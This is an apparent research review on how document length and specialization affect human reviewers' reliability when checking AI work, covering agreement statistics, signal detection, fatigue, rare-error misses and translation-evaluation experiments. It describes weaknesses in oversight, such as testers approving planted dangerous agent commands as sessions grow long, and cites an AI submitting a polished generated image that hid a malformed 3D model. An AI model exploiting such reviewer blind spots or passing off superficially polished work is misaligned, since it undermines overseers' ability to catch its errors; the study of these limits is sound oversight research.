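# How the reliability of human oversight changes with the length and specialization of the material

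## What reliable review means and how it is measured

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system produces and stepping in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as deliberate, meaning that an organization has assigned it to someone, and divides it into layers. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient works in real time. A designer who watches for drift over many patients and retrains the system works at the systemic layer, and a hospital compliance officer who can order that retraining works at the compliance layer. The EU AI Act's provision on human oversight, available on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people in charge of a high-risk system be able to understand, monitor, override and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency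 to rely on a machine's output without checking it.

All of these arrangements depend at some point on a person who reviews a piece of AI work and decides whether it is acceptable. *Oversight reliability* means how often that decision is right and how much different reviewers agree.

Developers use such verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect people's ratings of a model's answers and adjust the model toward the answers raters preferred. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that this training passes the errors raters make under time pressure on to the model, and can reward work that merely looks good.

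People also grade finished work to measure what a model can do. In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects in architecture, animation, data analysis and similar trades, human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one by a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the evaluators accepted 6.3% of the projects delivered by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while an automated judge accepted 17.9%, and the Center kept the human graders.

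People also approve actions before an AI agent carries them out. In the manual mode of Claude Code, a programming agent, the user allows or refuses each proposed command. Users allow 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are presumably harmless, so we can't tell from the percentage alone how carefully users checked them.

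People reviewing without help can be quite inaccurate. Shi and colleagues gave online raters 3,957 items, including agent plans that might be unsafe, factual claims, and transcripts in which a model might be lying. Groups of three, deciding by plurality, judged 62.5% of the items correctly, compared with 65.3% for the AI model tested alongside them. These figures don't measure the accuracy of oversight in general, because the researchers deliberately kept tasks on which both people and models make mistakes.

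Researchers call the wider problem *scalable oversight*. Amodei and colleagues (2016) used the term to mean making effective use of limited human oversight in training, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes both definitions and reports no known literature on scaling *human* oversight to large volumes of AI output. Much of the useful evidence therefore comes from fields where people have long had to check bulky or technical material, such as annotation, legal document review and code review.

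### Length, specialization and what varies with them

*Length* is how much material one verdict covers, counted in words, lines, steps or documents. *Specialization* is how much knowledge of a particular field a correct verdict requires. Material can be short but specialized, such as a three-line proof that perhaps only a few topologists can check, or long but unspecialized, such as a thousand hotel receipts that anyone could check against a ledger in a week.

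Length depends on the choice of the *unit of judgment*, the portion of material that receives one verdict. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed a researcher whose team was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Witnesses and lawyers interrupted each other so often that single sentences were hard to code, and the team chose longer passages because it expected better agreement. This lost some detail, since a remark that a jury heard three times now counted once. A longer unit is therefore sometimes easier to judge, at least when the shorter one splits a thought.

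In real material neither length nor specialization varies alone, and a study that finds worse review of longer documents may have found something else.

Difficulty is the most obvious factor to confuse with length, because hard problems often take more pages, but page count is a poor measure of difficulty. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that AI agents do not succeed less often on jobs that took human professionals longer. Current models finish in minutes some jobs that would take a person hours, and fail at quick ones such as transcribing music. This result is about doing the work, and reviewing it may follow a different pattern, but it is reason enough to measure difficulty separately from length.

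When a study gives reviewers the same total time for texts of different lengths, they have less time per word on the longer ones. In half an hour, a reviewer can read 3,000 words at 100 words a minute, but would have to skim 30,000 words at 1,000 a minute. A drop in accuracy on the longer text would reflect haste as much as length. Removing the time limit helps only if reviewers then choose to spend ten times as long on the longer text.

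Reviewers can mistake fluency, the polish of the writing or presentation, for correctness. For one architecture project on the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking bathroom picture that came from an image generator, while its 3D model was malformed. A reviewer has to open the project in modeling software to discover this, so the polish also increases the specialization needed for a correct verdict. Claims of diligence can also mislead. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attached accounts of the checking supposedly done to a series of recommendations, ranging from none at all to an eight-step narrative. The accounts changed the verdicts, and the effect depended on the checking claimed, not just on length. The overseers were AI models, so the experiment is more useful as a lesson in design than as evidence about people.

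How often reviewers correctly reject flawed documents depends on how many flaws each document contains. Suppose a reviewer notices each flaw independently with probability 0.3 and rejects a document on noticing one. The reviewer will then reject a document with one flaw 30% of the time and a document with five flaws 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If long documents contain more flaws, reviewers will seem to judge them better, although they still miss 70% of the flaws. False alarms accumulate the same way. A 2% chance of a mistaken objection on each page becomes a 64% chance of at least one over fifty pages.

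Reviewers also become less reliable as they make more judgments. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with its agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, although they were still judging one command at a time. Fatigue and habit would explain that drop, and both will also affect the results of a study of long documents if reviewers have to work a long day.

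Comparisons between experts and lay reviewers have the same problem, because the two groups may differ in pay, patience and familiarity with the tools as well as in knowledge.

### Being right and agreeing

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the right answer. *Agreement* is the share of items on which independent reviewers give the same verdict. Measuring accuracy requires someone to know the right answers, but agreement can be computed without them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) draws this distinction for AI judges, and it applies equally to people. Agreement is easier to measure, and researchers often report it in place of accuracy.

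The substitution is risky because reviewers can share a mistake. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, describe observers who code "student engagement" as raising a hand. These observers will agree almost perfectly but miss every engaged student who sits quietly. Even a judge that always returns the same verdict is perfectly consistent, as *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves. In that paper's tests, seven AI judges scored 0.945 for consistency but only 0.319 for responding to changes in what they were supposed to judge.

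Disagreement among annotators is just as hard to interpret. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) calls it "human label variation" when several answers are plausible, and cites earlier work that found such variation in at least 20% of the data examined. But some apparent variation is error. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled 500 items, explained their labels, and then judged their own and one another's explanations. They often found errors among labels that had seemed legitimately different, yet items still had an average of 1.28 acceptable labels after peer judgments were used to remove the errors. A later analysis of the same task, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), traced much of the disagreement to the stable habits of particular annotators rather than to ambiguous items.

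Harvey and colleagues sort the causes of bad or conflicting verdicts into five categories: annotator error, ambiguous instructions, items that lack necessary information, subjectivity, and an annotator unsuited to the task. Length can contribute to more than one of these. For example, a tired reader of a long report makes errors, while a reader shown only step 40 of an agent's run may have too little information for anyone to judge it correctly.

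### Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 100 reports, including 5 that they both flag. They both pass 85, so their raw agreement is (5 + 85) / 100 = 90%. If each had flagged 10 reports at random, the probability that both would flag a given report would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and the probability that both would pass it would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

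Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, work through this case and others with the same raw agreement. Here are three of them, restated as flags on 100 reports:

| Flags by A | Flags by B | Flags in common | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 90% | 62% | 0.74 |

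The spread is partly justified, since reviewers who never flag the same report have given no evidence that they are detecting anything. But kappa also changes with the frequency of flaws, even when the reviewers' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two independent reviewers each catch 95% of flawed reports and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. They agree on 90.5% of reports however many are flawed, but kappa is 0.81 if half the reports are flawed and 0.45 if one in twenty is. Comparing kappa between short and long documents therefore requires knowing how common flaws were in each set.

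*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) shows the problem in current data. Annotators answered yes to one question only 11.8% of the time, and a multi-rater version of kappa was 0.411, while an index that depends less on how often each answer occurs was 0.846 for the same answers. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* reports a deeper objection, that the correction for chance treats reviewers as if they always guessed. Two people may pass most reports because they can see that most are sound. For these reasons, fixed thresholds for "good" kappa deserve little trust, and according to Thomas and colleagues the recommended values have ranged from 0.4 to 0.8.

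### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Even when the right answers are known, accuracy mixes two kinds of mistake. The *catch rate* is the share of flawed items that a reviewer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that a reviewer flags. Suppose 10 of 100 reports are flawed. A reviewer who rejects all 100 has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, and an accuracy of 10%. One who approves all 100 has 0% on both rates and an accuracy of 90%. Neither can tell a flawed report from a sound one, even though the first has a perfect catch rate.

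Signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to the oversight of AI, separates the ability to discriminate from the readiness to reject. Write z for the function that turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Then:

- sensitivity, d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- criterion, c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

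A negative criterion means the reviewer leans toward rejection. A reviewer with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has a sensitivity of about 1.7 and a criterion of 0. A second reviewer, with rates of 95% and 48%, has nearly the same sensitivity but a criterion of −0.8. The second reviewer is about as good at telling flawed work from sound work, but objects more readily to both.

Chen and colleagues found a shift of this sort in their AI overseers. Pooled catch rates stayed between 99.3% and 100% however detailed the account of checking became, but one overseer's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. Human raters in the Shi study shifted the other way. Their accuracy on detailed unsafe agent plans fell from 89.7% without AI assistance to 81.2% with one kind and 84.9% with another, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. A greater readiness to approve plans would produce both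 changes, although the researchers caution that their comparison does not establish that the assistance caused them.

### Kinds of study

Five designs supply most of the evidence on length and specialization, and they answer different questions.

- Agreement studies give the same items to several reviewers. They show how much a verdict depends on who happens to give it, and leave open whether anyone is right.
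- Planted-error studies insert known flaws. They give a catch rate for flaws of that sort, and a false-alarm rate too if sound items are in the mix; natural flaws may be harder or easier to find.
- Repeat reviews send the same material through again, to the same people or to others. They show how stable a verdict is and what an earlier pass missed. In annotation research, checks of the same person at two points in time are very rare: Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.
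- Field records, such as logs of approvals or code reviews, show what people do in ordinary work. Nobody knows how many flaws they missed, and the long or technical items usually differ from the rest in other ways.
- Trials of remedies compare review with and without some form of help. They can show that the help changed reliability on the task at hand, provided that chance decided who received it and both groups had the same time.

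## Why long or specialized material should be harder to judge

A reviewer could misjudge long or technical material for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. Four simple models help to separate these reasons. They use round numbers chosen for illustration rather than fitted to data, so the direction of each result matters more than the exact percentage.

### Limited time

Imagine a reviewer looking for an error in one part of a document, such as a section. Let the chance of catching it within t minutes be

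1 − exp(−0.2t)

The reviewer needs five minutes on average to find the error, and each extra minute raises the chance of finding it by less than the one before. If the reviewer spreads an hour evenly over 10 parts, each part gets six minutes and the catch rate is 70%. With 60 parts, each gets one minute and the catch rate falls to 18%.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies this formula to the checking of AI drafts and traces it to Koopman's 1946 work on search theory. The formula describes a reviewer who looks steadily with no idea where the error is. Real reviewers often also need time to understand a part before they can notice anything wrong with it. If that takes two minutes, spending one minute on each of 60 parts catches nothing, while spending six minutes on each of ten parts and ignoring the other fifty catches about 9% of errors. If reviewers didn't need that time, the first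 approach would catch 18% of errors and the second 12%.

Specialization affects the rate at which a reviewer finds errors, set at 0.2 per minute above. A reviewer who partly knows the field might find errors at a rate of 0.05 per minute, which gives a catch rate of 26% after six minutes and 70% after twenty-four. More time helps this reviewer, but it doesn't help one who wouldn't recognize the error on seeing it.

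Removing the deadline may not solve the problem either, because reviewers have other things to do. In Lijo's model, a reviewer stops when another minute of checking is expected to save less than a minute of later work. Lijo gives the example of a defect that takes an average of five minutes to find, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if it slips through. The reviewer should then let defects through in 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts. This result is the same for any initial defect rate above that level.

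If the document is six times as long, so that the defect takes 30 minutes to find, and the other costs stay the same, the share that slips through rises to 30/590, or 5.1%. If a fifth of drafts are defective, the reviewer spends about 16 minutes on a short draft and 41 on a long one, and the catch rate drops from 96% to 75%. So even without a deadline, a sensible reviewer would check long documents less thoroughly, unless a missed defect in a long document did more damage.

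Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, which behaved more crudely than the model predicted. It checked either most of a draft or very little, and switched between the two near the point where checking stopped being worthwhile. It is an open question whether people do the same.

### False alarms that add up

As noted earlier, a reviewer who wrongly flags 2% of sound parts, and rejects a document after any flag, will reject 64% of sound 50-part documents. If this reviewer also flags 80% of flawed parts, they will reject 93% of 50-part documents that contain one flawed part (1 − 0.2 × 0.98⁴⁹). The difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate therefore falls from 0.78 for a single part to 0.29 for a 50-part document.

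Requiring two flags to reject a document doesn't help here. The reviewer then rejects 26% of sound documents and 55% of those with one error, so the difference is still 29 percentage points.

The reviewer could also require stronger evidence before objecting. To reject only 2% of sound 50-part documents, the reviewer has to lower the false-alarm rate to about 0.04% per part. If the reviewer's sensitivity stays the same (a d′ of about 2.9), the catch rate per part falls from 80% to about 32%. A reviewer who is reluctant to reject good work will therefore miss a larger share of flaws in long documents, even with unlimited time and no fatigue.

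Rechecking is a better way to handle false alarms. If the reviewer can return to each flag and withdraw the mistaken ones, false alarms take up minutes of the reviewer's time instead of causing wrong verdicts. But the reviewer needs enough knowledge to settle the doubt, so rechecking is least feasible for specialized material.

### Errors between parts

Some errors show up only when two parts of a document are compared. A budget on page 4 may contradict a staffing table on page 31 even though each looks fine alone. With n parts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, which makes 45 pairs for 10 parts and 1,225 for 50. At ten seconds a pair, comparing them all takes under eight minutes for 10 parts and almost three and a half hours for 50.

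The number of pairs of passages overstates the work, because most pairs have nothing to do with each other and nobody compares them all. Readers rely on memory to bring back an earlier passage when a later one touches on the same thing, so the reliability of their checking depends on how well they remember.

Readers do not detect contradictions very dependably. In *Validation of illustrated texts*, Frick and Schüler (2026) gave 180 people twenty stories of about 190 words each, one sentence at a time, and asked whether each sentence was consistent with everything before it. In half the stories, a late sentence contradicted an earlier one. For example, two friends saw men playing cards in the park, and later one friend wanted to go back to the chess game. Readers flagged 57% of the contradictions, and wrongly flagged 4% to 5% of the same sentences when they appeared in consistent stories.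 In signal detection terms, these rates give a sensitivity of about 1.9 and a criterion of about 0.8, which means readers leaned strongly toward accepting sentences as consistent.

These readers knew what to look for, and the researchers had excluded people who failed attention checks. Forgetting doesn't explain most of the misses either. Readers of the contradictory versions picked the earlier detail about 70% of the time when asked afterwards which game the men had been playing. Many remembered the fact but failed to connect it with the later sentence that contradicted it.

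A reviewer with a document open has an advantage over these readers, since a text search for "chess" would find the problem in seconds. But the stories took about a minute to read, and the conflicting sentences were only a paragraph apart. The result probably overestimates how well people notice contradictions when they read a long report once from start to finish, and underestimates how well they do when they search it.

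Errors seem harder to notice when readers must combine information to find them, and when that information is spread out. According to *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, early experiments consistently found that people miss fewer spelling mistakes than errors of grammar or meaning, which depend on several words or sentences. *Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading* cites evidence that contradictions are harder to notice when the conflicting statements are not next to each other.

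One likely reason is that working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, is limited. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments by Chen and Cowan in which people who could not silently rehearse a list recalled about three chunks of it, however long it was. A chunk could be a single word or a familiar pair of words.

Specialization can make a document effectively longer for readers who can't group its details into chunks. To a chemist, "Grignard reaction" may be a single chunk that includes the knowledge that water ruins the reaction, so a wet solvent two pages later stands out. A layperson has to hold the reagent, the solvent and the warning about moisture separately, if the text gives a warning at all. *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory* likewise notes that how much people can hold depends on their expertise and the complexity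 of the material.

Findings from laboratory memory tests that use lists apply only loosely to documents, because reviewers can take notes and turn back. The limit on working memory should matter most for comparisons that people make in their heads. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli studied this in 50 people reviewing code, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. Reviewers with a larger working memory were better at finding defects that can be identified only by combining separate pieces of code.

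### Missing knowledge

Organizations often deal with unreliable reviewers by adding more of them. Whether this works depends on what the reviewers know. If five independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. Condorcet proved in 1785 that adding independent voters makes the majority more reliable when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable when each is more likely to be wrong.

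A judge who knew nothing and tossed a coin would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. Judges do worse than that only when something misleads them, such as a popular misconception or a fluent wrong answer.

The calculation also overstates how independent the judges' errors are, because judges with similar educations tend to have similar gaps in knowledge. Suppose that 60% of the items need only general knowledge, and each judge is right on 90% of those. The other 40% need a specialist, and each judge is right on 15%. Individual accuracy is again 60%. The majority of five is right on 99% of the general items and 3% of the specialized ones, or 61% overall. The four extra judges raise accuracy by about half a percentage point, compared with eight points if their errors were independent.

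### Rare errors

Judges can also do worse than chance on flawed items because they have come to expect sound ones. Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the *low-prevalence effect*. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalyzed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, as expected when the average voter is wrong more than half the time. Voting reduced misses when cancerous cells were more common.

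A single error affects a smaller share of a longer document. It affects 10% of the parts in a ten-part document and 2% in a 50-part document.

In laboratory studies, people searching for rare targets become much more willing to answer "absent". Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a standardized shift of 1.80, with no reliable loss of sensitivity. If this holds for documents, reviewers of mostly sound work can still tell good from bad but are less willing to object.

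The effect may be smaller in document review. Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias, and the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Reviewers seldom get such feedback. Without it, people who classify items along a continuum sometimes do the opposite, widening a category as clear examples become scarce. A reviewer looking for weak arguments in a strong report might start to flag mildly imperfect ones, though a reviewer looking for wrong dates has less room to widen the category.

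Inattention may partly explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls and were asked at intervals whether their minds had wandered. Much of the low-prevalence effect disappeared from the statistical models once their answers were included, though the researchers still think rarity has some direct effect. The causal claim is tentative because the study relied on self-reports and did not manipulate mind wandering.

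Readers also daydream about 30% of the time, according to *Mind wandering during first- and foreign-language reading*. If they catch nothing during that time, the catch rates in the first model drop from 70% to 57% for 10 parts, and from 18% to 13% for 60. It is less clear whether specialized text makes readers daydream more. *Mind wandering increases linearly with text difficulty* (Kahmann, Ozuer and colleagues, 2021) found more daydreaming during harder texts, but other research has found more during easy ones.

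Training does not seem to eliminate the low-prevalence effect, since studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found it in radiologists and airport screeners. Of the attempted remedies described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of common targets with feedback worked, and they also raised false alarms. Epping and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a field experiment with 290 annotators on a medical labeling platform. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the images to be labeled, but annotators missed fewer of them when half of the feedback images were cancerous.

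All of these tasks involve looking at images. Finding a flawed inference on page 40 of a document also takes reasoning, so the size of the effect in documents is unknown. It seems safer to assume that the effect has the same direction, at least for clear-cut errors.

### Time on task

A long document also takes longer to review, and people get worse at watching for things the longer they do it. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on this decline. In Mackworth's 1948 experiments, observers detected fewer brief signals after the first half hour. A telephone call or a half-hour break could restore their performance, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. In a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions, See and colleagues found an average standardized drop in sensitivity of 0.71.

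Researchers disagree about whether observers lose sensitivity. When false alarms are already close to zero, growing caution can look like a loss of sensitivity because the false-alarm rate has no room to fall. Lapses of attention can also look like a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept both points but think critics go too far in dismissing every loss of sensitivity. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes the decline in performance as among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and its cause as still a central question.

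The classic experiments are a poor match for reading, though, because their signals usually vanish within moments. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline for signals that stay in view. Text stays on the page, but a reader who skims past a sentence and never returns to it gets only one brief chance to notice an error, as in the experiments.

Longer decision tasks more closely resemble document review. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects*, written with meetings of cancer specialists in mind, found that after more than an hour people try to maintain their speed at the expense of accuracy. If so, a tired reviewer would keep reading at the usual pace but miss more on each page. The falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers fits this pattern. So does an experiment in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023),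 in which people were less likely to notice bugs in code files shown lower down.

### Why agreement can rise while detection falls

Reviewers who miss more errors may agree with one another more often. In the earlier example of reviewers with one hour each, the catch rate falls from 70% for 10-part documents to 18% for 60-part documents. If half of the documents contain an error and nobody raises false alarms, two independent reviewers agree on 79% of the 10-part documents and 85% of the 60-part documents. Agreement rises because both reviewers pass nearly all of the longer documents. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, falls from 0.54 to 0.10.

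Averaging numerical scores can hide the problem. Suppose a reviewer rates each part of a document out of ten and averages the ratings, and each rating varies at random with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard deviation of the average is 0.63 points for 10 parts and 0.28 for 50, so different reviewers' scores are closer together on the longer document. But an error that lowers one part's rating by 5 points lowers the average by 0.5 points for 10 parts and only 0.1 for 50, so the effect of the error shrinks faster than the random variation.

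Reviewers who cannot form a firm opinion of a long document may score it near the middle of the scale, and annotation experiments provide some evidence of this. Such scores would also raise agreement among reviewers without helping anyone find the bad reports.

### How a study could test the models

Each model makes a prediction that could turn out to be false:

- If limited time is the whole problem, reviewers who get six minutes per part should catch the same share of planted errors in 10 parts as in 60. A lower catch rate in the longer document would point to fatigue, rarity or something else. Researchers can check for fatigue by moving the same error between the beginning and the end, as *First Come First Served* (2022) did with five code files.
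- If false alarms add up, reviewers who reject on any flag should reject 2% of sound one-part documents, 18% of sound ten-part documents and 64% of sound 50-part documents. If they reject fewer long documents than this, their catch rate per part will show whether they have become more reluctant to object.
- If comparison between parts is the difficulty, contradictions should become harder to catch as documents grow, while errors confined to one part stay equally easy when time per part is constant. Moving two contradictory passages further apart in a document of fixed length would separate distance from length.
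- If knowledge is missing, extra time should help little, and extra judges should make the majority worse on items that most individuals get wrong. A short lesson on the relevant point should help more than either. If people who have had the lesson still miss the errors in long documents but catch them in short extracts, knowledge was not the main obstacle.

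## Annotation experiments that change how much is judged at once

Some of the most direct experiments on how much to judge at once come from machine translation, where evaluators can score a text one sentence at a time or as a whole. Most of the systems in the older experiments translated each sentence separately, so the results are outdated as a measure of how well AI translates. They are still relevant to human judgment because evaluators do much the same job today, reading a text they didn't produce and deciding how good it is.

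### One score per sentence or one per article

For *On the Same Page?*, Castilho (2020) hired five professional translators to rate news articles that Google Translate had translated from English into Brazilian Portuguese. In one condition, they saw and scored random sentences one at a time. In the other, they read whole articles, each about 15 sentences and 330 words long, and gave each article a single score. They rated adequacy (how much of the meaning survived) and fluency on four-point scales, and ranked Google's translations against DeepL's.

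Castilho used two sets of 32 articles, matched for length and readability. Translators 1 and 2 judged set A as sentences and set B as articles, while translators 3 and 4 did the reverse. Cohen's kappa for each pair was:

| | Set A, sentences (1 and 2) | Set A, articles (3 and 4) | Set B, sentences (3 and 4) | Set B, articles (1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.34 | −0.06 |
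| Ranking | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Fluency | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Agreement on adequacy and ranking was lower for articles than for sentences in both sets. It was also lower within each pair of translators, so a difference between the pairs can't explain the whole pattern. The fluency results were mixed. Translators 3 and 4 agreed more on articles than on sentences, and translators 1 and 2 barely agreed on either.

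Each kappa for articles depends on only 32 verdicts from each of two people, so its margin of error is roughly 0.2 to 0.3 in either direction. The gap between 0.13 and 0.01 could easily be due to chance. The gap between 0.34 and −0.06 is too large for that explanation, but different people produced the two figures, and translator 1 admitted to working while distracted. Castilho brought in the fifth translator to repeat translator 1's work. With the extra scores included, agreement on adequacy was still lower for articles, at 0.01 against 0.04 in set A and −0.12 against 0.34 in set B. The same reanalysis gives a fluency kappa of 0.88 with a raw agreement of 63%, which looks like a misprint because kappa can't exceed raw agreement. Castilho treats the results as qualitative evidence, which seems right.

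The translators also worked faster on articles. They had no time limit, but the four with usable logs spent between a quarter and two-thirds as long on 500 sentences in articles as on 500 separate sentences. They saved some of this time because they entered scores for only 32 items instead of 500. Even so, they found the articles much more tiring, rating them 1.8 on average on a scale from 1 (very tiring) to 6, compared with 3.2 for separate sentences. Haste and fatigue may explain some of the disagreement.

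Their comments suggest another reason. One translator decided that mistranslated sporting terms in an article about golf had left "little" of the meaning intact. A second saw only minor issues and answered "all of it", and a third chose "most of it". They seem to have disagreed more about how much the faults mattered than about whether there were any. An article mixes good and bad sentences, and anyone who gives it a single score has to decide how much each one counts. More than 60% of the adequacy scores for articles were "most of it", the second-highest grade. This is consistent with unsure reviewers choosing grades closer to the middle of the scale, but many of the articles may have deserved that grade.

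The experiment changed both how much text the translators could see and how much of it each score covered. Castilho (2021), in *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project*, separated the two by having eight translators score each sentence with the full text in view. The gap in agreement nearly closed. Kappas for adequacy were 0.29 and 0.22 on two new sets of texts, compared with 0.32 and 0.24 for random sentences. For fluency and ranking, agreement was higher with the full text in one set and lower in the other. The translators found this arrangement easier and less tiring than judging random sentences. Having to sum up an article in one score seems to have lowered agreement more than having to read it.

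### What a whole article reveals

Raters' agreement about sentences is worth little if they can't see the important errors in them. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues reported, based on crowd workers' ratings of single sentences, that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had experienced professionals compare the same human and machine translations, both as random sentences and as whole articles.

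Four raters saw the Chinese source and chose the version that better conveyed its meaning. Four others saw only the English and chose the better text. Each rater judged 55 articles and 120 sentences, and could declare a tie. The researchers scrambled the words of one version in some pairs to check that raters were paying attention, and raters rarely missed these. Their choices on the remaining items were:

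| | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% | 0.14 |
| Adequacy, articles | 37% | 11% | 52% | 0.13 |
| Fluency, sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% | 0.13 |
| Fluency, articles | 22% | 29% | 50% | 0.32 |

When judging adequacy, raters had no statistically significant preference between human and machine translations of single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translations of whole articles. One reason is that some errors are inconsistencies between sentences. In a six-sentence article about an app, the machine translation called the app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) gives a similar example, in which the machine translated a festival's name two ways, one of them "2016 Python Cultural Festival".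 Someone who sees only that sentence, without the Chinese source, has little reason to object.

Läubli and colleagues assumed that the human translations were better without establishing this independently. The inconsistent names support the assumption for some articles, but the study has no answer key for the rest.

Context can also help people understand the sentence they are judging. One sentence in Castilho's 2020 experiment was about football and contained the words "fired", "box" and "Hazard", a player's surname. One translator recognized the sport and judged that the translation kept none of the meaning. Two others gave the translation full marks for adequacy, and one of them could not tell whether "Hazard" was a name.

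More context can improve verdicts but lower agreement. Suppose an article contains an inconsistency that nobody could detect from any single sentence. Two reviewers who judge each sentence separately will both pass the article, so they agree but are both wrong. If they read the whole article instead, and each independently notices the inconsistency with probability 0.6, each is right 60% of the time, but they agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the probability of noticing rises to 0.9, agreement rises to 82%.

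In the Läubli experiment, however, agreement stayed level for adequacy and rose for fluency. Castilho's translators agreed less when they ranked whole articles, but both versions were machine translations. If the two were about equally good, reading the whole article would have revealed less to agree on. Agreement also depends on raters' habits. When judging the adequacy of articles, one of Läubli's raters never declared a tie, while another declared ties for 15 of 50 articles.

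### Seeing the whole text without judging it

Even when raters can see the full text, their scores for individual sentences may not reflect faults between sentences. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested this with recent AI systems in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*. Ten professional translators made 18,420 ratings of English-to-Korean translations, scoring each segment (a sentence or paragraph) out of 100. Some segments appeared alone, some in a document by a single translator, and others in a document that the researchers had stitched together from the work of nine AI systems and a human. Korean verb endings show how formally the writer is addressing the reader, so a stitched document could switch levels of formality between sentences. The researchers instructed raters to mark such inconsistencies and lower the score.

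The stitched documents nevertheless scored 86.9 on average and the coherent ones 86.1. Raters also marked about the same number of errors per segment, 2.37 in the stitched documents and 2.31 in the coherent ones. Yet the incoherence was easy to notice. When the researchers showed three other readers pairs of passages and asked which came from a single translator, the readers picked the coherent passage in 87.3% of 102 pairs.

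Kim and colleagues conclude that raters could perceive the incoherence but had nowhere to record it in the scoring system. The evidence that they could perceive it is indirect, because the readers who spotted it were comparing two versions and were asked directly about consistency. The raters may never have noticed it, just as many readers in the Frick and Schüler experiment remembered a fact but overlooked the sentence that contradicted it. Either way, an organization that wants a verdict on consistency should probably ask for one separately.

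Agreement in the study also depended on the unit used to calculate it. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Segment by segment, raters agreed more about stitched documents (0.23) than coherent ones (0.15). When the researchers compared scores for whole documents, raters agreed less about stitched documents (0.13) than coherent ones (0.19). Part of this reversal comes from the study's design, because different raters saw different stitched versions of the same document.

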